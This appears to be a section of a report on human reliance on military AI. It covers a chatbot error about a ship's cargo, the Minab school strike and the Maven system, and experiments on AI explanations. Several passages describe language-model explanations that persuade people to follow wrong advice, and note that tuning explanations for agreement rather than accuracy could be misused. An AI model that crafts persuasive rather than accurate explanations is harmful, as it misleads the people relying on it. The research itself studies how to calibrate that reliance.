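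Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

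That second step probably helped the error pass up the chain. A chatbot's answer on a screen is easy to recognize as AI output, but a formatted report looks like the work of people who have weighed their sources. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look conventional. Officials discovered only just before the operation that AI had helped to produce it. Until then, however well trained they were, they could not have calibrated their reliance on the chatbot, because they did not know one had been used.

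CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The use of classified signals intelligence points to a government system, unless the analyst pasted the material into a commercial one. A former senior official told CNN that internal government tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. Neither Ynet nor Schuler explains what made officials look again, what they compared the report with, or whether a supervisor had read it before it went out. If a routine check caught the error, even late, it would probably catch a similar one again, which is less certain if someone acted on a hunch. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in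 the Middle East, gave no immediate comment.

A better-trained analyst would probably have caught this error. The analyst had information about the manifest and could have compared it with the chatbot's answer. The officials who later found the mistake seem to have done so by examining the report more closely, although the published accounts do not rule out that they collected new intelligence. The analyst needed to know that a language model can write a false identification as fluently as a true one, and that asking a model to format a finding does not test it. The claim was also unusual enough, and the consequences serious enough, to justify going back to the original documents.

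Training might not have been enough. Many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses, and an analyst who cannot tell which use a manifest describes needs a specialist rather than a course on chatbots. The organisation also gave its analysts little guidance. The Pentagon has principles that require AI systems to be traceable and personnel to exercise appropriate judgment, but Schuler writes that CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, and that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had published a strategy in January to make the military "AI-first". A line at the top of the report saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have taken almost no effort to add and would have shown every later reader what to check.

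### How Maven handles a target

The Minab strike went through a more elaborate process, which included the Maven Smart System. An analyst who confirms one of Maven's detections can go on to plan a strike in the same program. As CSIS describes the Defense Department's demonstrations, the user selects the target, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches its effects through the same sensor feeds. The department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. In 2024, Central Command's version displayed data from 179 sources on one map.

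Maven also contains large language models, which Palantir connects to the rest of the software. Users can ask them questions in ordinary language, and the models can search for patterns in thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which examines satellite images for the military, said the models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Anthropic's model Claude has done this work, including in the Iran war. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, and President Donald Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude.

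Reports differ on how much Claude contributed to choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Lyngaas writes that Claude and similar tools sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. Albergotti's (2026) *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven suggests the targets. Defense One likewise warns against treating Claude as a standalone targeting system. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since a summary that brings a building to a planner's attention is close to a suggestion.

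Targets can reach Maven in two ways. Software detects new or moving targets, such as a launcher on a road, in live video. The military also selects fixed sites in advance, which it calls deliberate targets. According to Albergotti, who interviewed former military leaders, Central Command keeps a list of these that the United States has built up over decades, and military lawyers examine it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people review the targets again, and if they notice an anomaly, they are supposed to request a closer check by software that compares satellite images for changes. A commander then decides whether to strike.

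One more check, target vetting, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that it is optional.

The compound at Minab was almost certainly a deliberate target. If so, Maven's image recognition would not have had to classify the building, because people had put it on the target list years earlier.

### The school at Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood within or beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds on the morning of 28 February. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a total of at least 175 in March. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre*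 (PressTV, 2026), from Iranian state media, reports 168, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports over 170.

According to The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed the school in 2019 and recorded the change to the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database entry, which still described a naval facility.

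The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Old data was also a problem before Minab. Target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes ten or twenty years out of date.

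The false description then moved up the chain. The Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command, according to a New York Times account that Gizmodo summarises. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command used it to create coordinates. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes the question that lawmakers put to the Pentagon: "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" When she wrote in late March, they were still waiting for an answer.

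According to Albergotti's sources, a verifier could have seen new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and could have found a fair amount of public information about a school on the base. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the target.

In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of noncombatants harmed over the past year, though they were judging many operations, not this strike specifically. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm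 Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one and that the Pentagon is using AI instead.

Bloomberg's investigation in September combined these explanations. In Erfan's summary, Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Jagran's *ईरान-अमेरिका युद्ध* (2026) reduces the same findings to old information and excessive reliance on AI. Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The officials' account and the Los Angeles Times report may not be independent, because the Defense Intelligence Agency gave Bloomberg its response to the Los Angeles Times findings.

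Turse reported in March that a preliminary finding blamed a US "targeting error" for the school strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the military opened an independent investigation that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also relays CNN's report that a separate intelligence review was running late. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them when Bloomberg published in September.

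### Who could have caught it?

Unlike in the ship case, the operator who used Maven shortly before the Minab strike may have seen nothing on the screen that looked wrong. Several other people had a chance to stop the error, and training would have helped some of them more than others.

| Person | Information at hand | Could better training have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Signs of change at the site | Little; the analyst noticed the changes and recorded them |
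| Staff who maintained the database | The old entry, on several occasions | Partly; they also needed the analyst's note or newer images |
| Reviewer one or two days before the strike | The entry and old images | Yes, if the reviewer could see how old they were and get newer ones |
| Military lawyer | A target described as a naval facility | Little; the legal advice depended on the description |
| Commander | A target from an established list | Yes, as a reason to order vetting |

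The 2019 analyst's case is the strongest evidence against blaming poor training, because the analyst did what a course in image analysis would teach. Perhaps a course could also have explained that notes in that tool did not reach the target database, but an organisation that knew this well enough to teach it would have done better to connect the two.

It is harder to tell whether the reviewers could have caught the error. The Decoder reports that The New York Times found the imagery was seven years old. That dates it to about 2019, the year the analyst noticed the changes, so it is unclear whether the pictures already showed the new walls. A trained reviewer might have spotted the walls if they were visible, but otherwise the only sign of trouble was the date. Reviewers can learn to ask for a new picture when the date is old, which is the sort of habit the adviser on the *Vincennes* needed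 with the altitude readout, but they must be able to see the date. Maven's single map puts entries from old databases beside live video, and an old entry could easily look as current as a new detection, though this is a guess about the design rather than a finding about Minab.

Time would have limited even a well-trained reviewer. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One team working without a break would have had about 1.4 minutes per target if it started 24 hours before the strikes, and 2.9 minutes if it started 48 hours before. Central Command presumably had several teams, and some targets would have needed little attention, so these figures only illustrate the time pressure. Searching the internet to check whether a building is a school takes a few minutes, so checking every building on the target list would take one person more than a working week.

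Commanders were in a different position because they could order others to check the targets. One former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone began the optional vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. A commander who knew how old some entries were would have had good reason to insist on vetting, if enough qualified people remained to do it.

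A civilian harm team might have caught the error without any training in Maven, because it would have worked from a map of civilian locations rather than the target entry. As the calculation for successive reviewers showed, a reviewer with separate evidence is more useful than another reviewer checking the same file.

### Was AI or the organisation at fault?

Soon after the Minab strike, officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more probable. Albergotti made the fullest case for this view in March, arguing that the people who built the target list had missed changes in satellite images and public information about a school. Albergotti noted that AI is mostly used to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab target was fixed and familiar. He also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because software can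 take in far more information than human analysts.

Crootof (2026), writing on the legal site Lawfare, also blames the organisation, but her account is less favourable to the Pentagon. She compares Minab to two earlier US strikes. One hit a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after forces misidentified them. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". Crootof treats Minab as another preventable tragedy, "with an AI twist".

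On the other side, Bloomberg's account lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes well beyond that, since AI is only one of them and the Pentagon has published nothing. Critics also point to the speed of the campaign. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that US forces hit over 3,000 targets in the first days and warned that oversight for human review of lethal decisions was underfunded. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the military has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign, but this does not establish what the tools did at Minab.

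The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is where the false entry came from, and the defenders of AI have the better evidence on that. The old label, the lost note and the missing connection between databases are all failures of people and record-keeping, and none of the accounts describes Maven's image recognition misidentifying a school as a naval facility. The other question is why nobody found the mistake in time. Reliance on Maven could have contributed by making it possible to strike so many targets so soon, with fewer people looking at each. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but even Shanahan, whom Albergotti quotes, sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

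Only the inquiry could settle whether this happened at Minab, because the answer depends on facts such as how long reviewers spent on the target and whether they assumed that software had already compared the images. The claim that AI would have avoided the error is no better established. Software that reads MIDB finds the same naval facility that people found. AI would have helped only if someone had given it current images or public listings and asked it to look for a conflict, and someone had acted on the answer.

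Most of the anonymous sources also have interests to protect. Officials who say AI was not to blame are defending a system that the Pentagon was about to make permanent, and former members of the civilian harm programme have reason to stress the harm done by its loss. On present evidence, the organisation produced the error. Heavy use of AI probably made the error harder to catch, but that is much less certain.

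The blame is divided differently in the ship case, where The Straits Times attributes the misidentified cargo to the analyst in its summary line and to the chatbot in the story itself. Both descriptions are fair, because the chatbot produced a false statement and the analyst passed it on. The command also had no common rule requiring the analyst to check it.

### The early use of Maven in Somalia

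One strike cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common in general. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, examined Maven's earliest use. Maven's image recognition reached Iraq, Syria and Baledogle airbase in Somalia, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased when Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm.

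Because the number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified, outside researchers can only compare the periods before and after it arrived, not strikes with and without it. This comparison cannot separate Maven's effect from other changes around the same time, such as looser rules on when to fire or an increase in strikes. It also includes strikes in which Maven may have played no part. Somalia was also an unusual test site. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called it "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time. The study is evidence against any confident claim that image recognition protected civilians from the start, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The 2017 software also had no language models and far fewer data sources than the 2026 system.

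Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria that is more useful for thinking about operators. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most surveillance was directed at it. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men in the vehicle died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim of harm. It later opened a second review but never released the results.

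Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The danger lay in treating that detection as evidence of a threat. Training can address this by teaching operators and commanders that a box around a vehicle gives no information about the people inside. But even a trained commander would have needed more observation to learn who they were, and during a raid there was little time for it and few cameras to spare.

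### What changed afterwards

Most of the changes since the Minab school strike have given AI a larger role. On 9 March, nine days after the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget, and moved its oversight to the Pentagon's chief AI office. In his memo, he justified the changes by the need to link forces and speed up decisions, not as a response to the strike. CSIS reports that the department has since requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget.

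After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced an initiative on agentic AI, software that carries out a series of steps by itself. The Decoder connects this with a proposal from some targeting experts for software that automatically compares target entries with public services such as Google Maps and flags conflicts for human review. That check might well have caught the school, but the basic repair would be to connect the databases or finish MARS. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both MIDB and MARS, did not directly address the flaws or the delay when Bloomberg asked. Its spokesperson instead referred to its analysts' thorough analysis.

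The rules have changed less than the software. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, points out that nothing requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit or account publicly after grave harm to civilians. By its count, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. An automatic comparison across a target list that long would flag many harmless discrepancies as well as serious ones, and someone would have to examine each before the strike. Central Command's civilian harm team still had only one person in July.

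## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

A reviewer who is warned that a target entry conflicts with a public map can check the map. Most explanations from AI systems give only a reason for the output or a confidence score, and the user has to decide whether that makes the output believable. Researchers have tested many such explanations, often on students or paid online volunteers, and a few of the tests used simulated military tasks.

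### What an explanation can offer

In the earlier examples, where a neural network labels a vehicle as a launcher and a chatbot misidentifies a ship's cargo, an explanation could give the user one of four things.

| What it offers | Example | How it could improve reliance | How it could merely persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one output | A highlighted patch of the picture, or a sentence about a raised tube | The patch turns out to be a shadow | A sensible reason comes with a wrong label |
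| Confidence | "Launcher, 62%" | The user spends more time on doubtful cases | The figure is high and the label is wrong |
| A view of the system's plan | A drone's proposed route, the limits it allows for and the expected result | The user knows of an obstacle that the plan ignores | A tidy plan rests on a false assumption |
| Evidence to check | A second image, or the line of the manifest that names the cargo | The user can settle the question | The system shows only evidence that fits its answer |

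Designers can combine different types of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) studies fact-checking with a language model that generates explanations of either its verdict or its uncertainty about the verdict.

An explanation that merely persuades makes people accept more advice, both right and wrong. This can still raise the accuracy of their decisions if the system is right often enough. Suppose the operator who accepted 95% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice now accepts 98% and 85%. The operator's accuracy rises from 88.5% to 89.7% if the system is right 90% of the time, but falls from 75.5% to 73.1% if the system is right 70% of the time. So a study in which explanations raised accuracy may only show that people accepted more advice from a system that was more accurate than they were.

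### The experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation; 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

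Explanations made no significant difference to either result. The shortfall against the better partner was −0.25 in the 142 comparisons where users got an explanation and −0.21 in the 228 where they did not. The shortfall was smaller with confidence figures (−0.12) than without them (−0.29), but that difference was not significant either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to both explanations and confidence figures.

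Who was better at the task mattered far more than whether the AI explained its advice. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (effect size 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One pair of experiments used the same interface for two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The likely reason is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

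This analysis compares studies that differed in many other ways, and it groups heatmaps with written arguments, so it could easily miss a type of explanation that works. The overall shortfall may also be out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no average loss or gain.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared explanations within a single study. They had noticed that in earlier papers crediting explanations with an improvement, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one, people alone detected deceptive reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions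 from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people working without the AI got 82% right, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and people who also saw highlighted words got 88%. On every task, adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone, even when a human expert had chosen the highlights.

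Two opposite effects cancelled out in the averages. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations persuaded people to accept the answer. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did 5% better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of them could see its mistakes themselves.

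Bansal and colleagues also tried to discourage blind agreement by showing people the case for the AI's second choice whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with those answers less often, but they still had to work out which answer was right, and their accuracy did not rise significantly.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write a fluent paragraph in support of its answer, which might be easier to use than a few highlighted words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026), a study led from the US Army Research Laboratory, tested this on 320 people. Participants saw predictions by OpenAI's GPT-4o of whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive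 or extremely persuasive style.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive texts also seemed to slow people down and make them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

The study is also relevant to whether these texts are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its output. When Marusich and colleagues changed only the final instruction to the model, the arguments became much more insistent, but the predictions stayed the same under all the instructions in 56 of 58 cases about income and 55 of 58 about students. How forceful an argument was therefore gave no indication of whether the prediction was right. In the logic task of Bansal and colleagues, people were swayed even by arguments that had nothing to do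 with the model. The researchers had condensed them from a test preparation book and written matching ones for the wrong answers.

Faithful explanations were easier to produce for early expert systems than for deep neural networks, which have no list of applied rules to print. The National Academies recount that early systems such as the medical program MYCIN could list the rules they had applied, though users often got more detail than they wanted.

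But an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers tuned explanations according to how they affected people's decisions. People trying to tell AI-written text from human writing were right 50.2% of the time with no explanation, 51.2% to 55.2% with five other kinds of explanation, and 63.8% with the tuned kind. Tuning on a language model's decisions instead of people's gave only 55.2%. A language model that read the untuned explanations was right 76.4% of the time, while people who read them did little better than chance, so what helps a model decide may not help a person. A developer could also misuse the method to produce very persuasive explanations by rewarding agreement instead of accuracy.

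*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for written reasons. In the study, 80 people each answered ten LSAT questions, six of which the AI got right. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and people who also read a language model's reasons scored 72.5%. The reasons raised the share of right answers that people accepted from 62.5% to 89.2% and the share of wrong answers that they corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%, and persuasion alone would not do both. People who read reasons written by human experts, which Cohen and colleagues took from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, scored only 55.5%.

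This result needs repeating because each group had only 20 people. The study also had no group working without AI, so it is unclear whether the team did better than people working alone. In a pilot by Bansal and colleagues, unaided people scored 67%, though their questions may have been easier.

Cohen and colleagues did not find the same benefit with visual puzzles in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. People alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, they solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between those who saw only its answer and those who also saw a written reason, a heatmap or the probability of each option. People who read written reasons corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

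A much larger analysis adds some support for written reasons. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool 420 papers on generative AI. People gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002), a difference that the 2024 analysis had not found. Language models may explain better than the older systems did. But the finding is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. The gains are also measured against people working alone, and an explanation can produce such gains by persuading people to follow an AI that performs better than they do. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the teams still did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35.

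### Simulated military tasks

Operators get the best results from transparency rather than from reasons for a single output. Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people manage several unmanned vehicles with a software agent whose recommendations they could use or reject, and compared three displays. The simplest showed what the agent was doing, the next added its reasoning, and the fullest also added its uncertainty.

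The National Academies report that adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised operators' correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding uncertainty raised correct use by only 2% but correct rejection by another 14%. Since operators improved at both, the display didn't just make them more likely to use the agent.

This contrasts with the beer reviews, and the task may explain why. A plan for several vehicles has parts that an operator can compare with the orders and the map, while the label on a picture does not. Other studies of transparency mostly found similar results. Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 of them and found that transparency helped people who had lost track of what an automated system was doing. But the displays varied widely, experiments have produced conflicting results on whether uncertainty figures add to the operator's workload, and too much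 information harmed some users.

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested a much simpler signal, tone of voice. They had 98 students look through a simulated submarine periscope and classify 96 ships by type and heading. A program called SAM gave spoken advice that was right half the time. All the students were told that SAM worked well in clear conditions and badly in haze and fog. For some, SAM also used a falling tone for correct advice and a rising, questioning tone for whichever part was wrong. Others heard a monotone, or tones that rose and fell at random.

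The researchers measured reliance with *d′*, a measure of how well a person separates right advice from wrong, regardless of how readily they accept advice. It averaged 4.54 with the meaningful tone, 2.06 with the monotone and 2.16 with the random one. For someone who rejects right advice at the same rate as they accept wrong advice, a *d′* of 2.06 means accepting about 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice, while 4.54 means about 99% and 1%. Students who heard the meaningful tone also improved during the session. Giving SAM a humanoid face instead of a camera lens made no difference.

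The effect was so large because the tone was never wrong. No real classifier can provide such a signal, because a system that could identify all its wrong outputs could withhold them. The experiment by Carter and colleagues shows how well people can use a reliable warning, but not how to build one. Neural networks often estimate their own confidence poorly, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's confidence figures before showing them to anyone.

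### Can the user check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a reason for these mixed results: explanations help a human-AI team outperform both the person and the AI working alone only if they let the user easily verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws the path, the user can check in a few seconds whether it runs into a wall. A blocked path does not prove that no other path exists, but the check lets people catch mistakes quickly, even when the AI is worse at mazes than they are.

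Most explanations do not let the user verify the AI's answer. Highlighting a reviewer's praise for a film's special effects does not show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the user still has to read the whole review. Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, verification matters more than faithfulness. An explanation that shows a path through a maze is useful if the path is open, even if it misdescribes how the system found it.

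Fok and Weld support their rule with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of these, the explanations did not allow verification, and the person and the AI together did not do better than either alone. In five, the explanations did allow verification, and the team did better than either alone. In the other three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, the team also did better than either alone, but it did so even when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification themselves, after the results had been published.

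Experiments outside that table are a fairer test, and they support the rule only in part. The study by Marusich and colleagues fits well, since a paragraph about a student's habits cannot prove that the student passed. The LSAT result fits less well, because Fok and Weld classed written arguments for logic questions as unverifiable, yet a language model's arguments helped people a great deal there. If those arguments helped because readers could check them step by step, written reasons should also have helped with the visual puzzles, where people can check a stated rule for the pattern against the pattern itself, but they did not. Unless there is some way to measure in advance how much work an explanation saves the user, the rule can fit almost any result.

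*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues in which people classified cases with no AI, with highlighted features or with similar past cases. Only the past cases improved overall performance. A similar past case proves nothing about the new one, but it gives the user something to compare it with.

SAM's tone of voice also improved reliance, although it did not let anyone verify a ship's heading. This is consistent with Fok and Weld, who accept that confidence helps and doubt only that explanations usually add to it. It seems, then, that a system can improve reliance either by showing evidence that settles the question or by reliably warning the user that an output is doubtful.

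For targeting, the rule at least suggests showing analysts evidence they can check. Highlighting a supposed launcher in an image does not help the analyst verify that it is one, but a second image from another angle might. For the Chinese ship, the most useful explanation would have been the relevant line of the manifest. At Minab, it would have been the date of the satellite image, shown beside a current image. Some military judgments cannot be checked when they are made. For example, no explanation would let an analyst verify today a prediction of what an enemy commander will do tomorrow.

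### Judging before seeing the advice

In another approach, users record their own judgment first, then see the system's advice and may revise. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means any procedure that makes people think about a case before they accept an answer. It addresses people's tendency to anchor on advice when they see it first.

In a study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles. Participants chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, with a chance to revise each time.

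| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy and left confidence about the same. The explanation made people more confident without making them more accurate. That added confidence is a particular problem in a chain of command, where a commander may rely on how sure the analyst sounds.

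The study also suggests a drawback of judging first. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but their final answers were far less accurate than that. For each extra point of initial confidence, the odds that a person would switch to the AI's conflicting answer were 42% lower. Keeping a confident first answer helps when it is right, but most first answers on these puzzles were wrong. People in the separate experiment, who saw the advice immediately, came much closer to the AI's accuracy. However, the puzzles and the AI's accuracy differed between the two experiments, and nobody in the staged study saw the advice first, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the order.

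The tiebreaker procedure that Berger and colleagues tested avoids the problem of people sticking to their first answers, but it needs extra people and did worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. So people can still miss the AI's errors even when they judge independently.

Other forms of cognitive forcing also have drawbacks. Fok and Weld note that these methods can improve accuracy but take more time and effort and leave users less satisfied. One variant withholds any recommendation and presents evidence for and against several options, so the user has to choose. Marusich and colleagues review work in which a permanent disclaimer tended to improve reliance on a language model, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.

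It may be enough to ask for human judgment only when the system is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues calculated that using the AI's answer whenever its top option was clearly ahead, and the person's answer otherwise, would have given 69.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the AI's probabilities. They calculated this afterwards from the same people's answers, so the idea is promising but has not been tested. It also depends on how well the AI's probabilities reflect its chance of being wrong.

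A targeting cell with a minute or two per target would not have time for a full independent judgment on each one. But it could show the analyst the picture for a few seconds before adding the box and the label. None of these experiments tried that, and a few seconds may not be enough to form a useful opinion.

### Do designers or operators need explanations?

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that armed forces expect too much from explanations in the field, and that explanations mainly serve the people who design and repair a system. If engineers can see why it chose a wrong target, they can correct the program or its training. When a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. A person who does oversee the system has little time to read in combat. Wood argues that a short explanation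 will probably omit the factor that caused the error, while a complete one will be too long and technical to use.

Explanations can also be badly misleading. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin of two heatmaps that show which parts of a picture of a dog were relevant to an image classifier. One shows the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", but they look almost the same. A user who saw only the first would probably find it convincing.

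Wood would rather have operators who know their system the way a handler knows a military dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind but, after long training together, can tell when it will behave and when it might not. An animal psychologist who understands dogs better in general might still be worse at predicting what that dog will do. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, and doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same. He worries that an organisation will treat explainability as a "check box" and give the system to people with only general training.

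Wood uses the *Vincennes* as an example and quotes a description that blames the crew's overconfidence in Aegis. That description doesn't fit the 1988 inquiry's findings well, but his main point still holds, because an explanation from Aegis would not have made the captain's adviser check the altitude.

The National Academies committee argues that operators do need this information, because the mental model they form in training will not stay accurate for long. Systems that learn can change their behaviour, remote updates can arrive with little notice, and forces may use a system in conditions it was not trained for. This is a good objection to the comparison with dogs. A dog's behaviour does not change completely overnight, and a program with tens of thousands of users cannot give each of them years with one stable system.

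The two sides partly agree. The committee also thinks that people cannot absorb long explanations under heavy workload. In fast operations, it expects explanations mostly to improve the user's mental model for next time, and decisions to depend on the display's transparency. It acknowledges that explanations can cause over-reliance even when they add no new information. Wood allows that explanations might help an operator who already knows the system well.

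They differ mainly over whether to show operators a system's reasons during a mission. Wood offers arguments and analogies but no experiments, and the unmanned vehicle study is evidence against the strongest version of his view, because operators who saw the agent's reasoning accepted and rejected its plans more accurately. That result may not extend from plans to picture labels, where the experiments provide little evidence that a heatmap helps operators and good evidence that a second image or a trustworthy warning does.

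The committee leaves open the question of when operators should receive explanations. According to its report, some researchers believe that operators in combat will be too busy to study any display of the system's reasoning. These researchers would instead provide the information in training and briefings before a mission or in reviews afterwards. The committee recommends research into which kinds of information to show on the screen and which to teach beforehand.

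## Does teaching people how a system works help?

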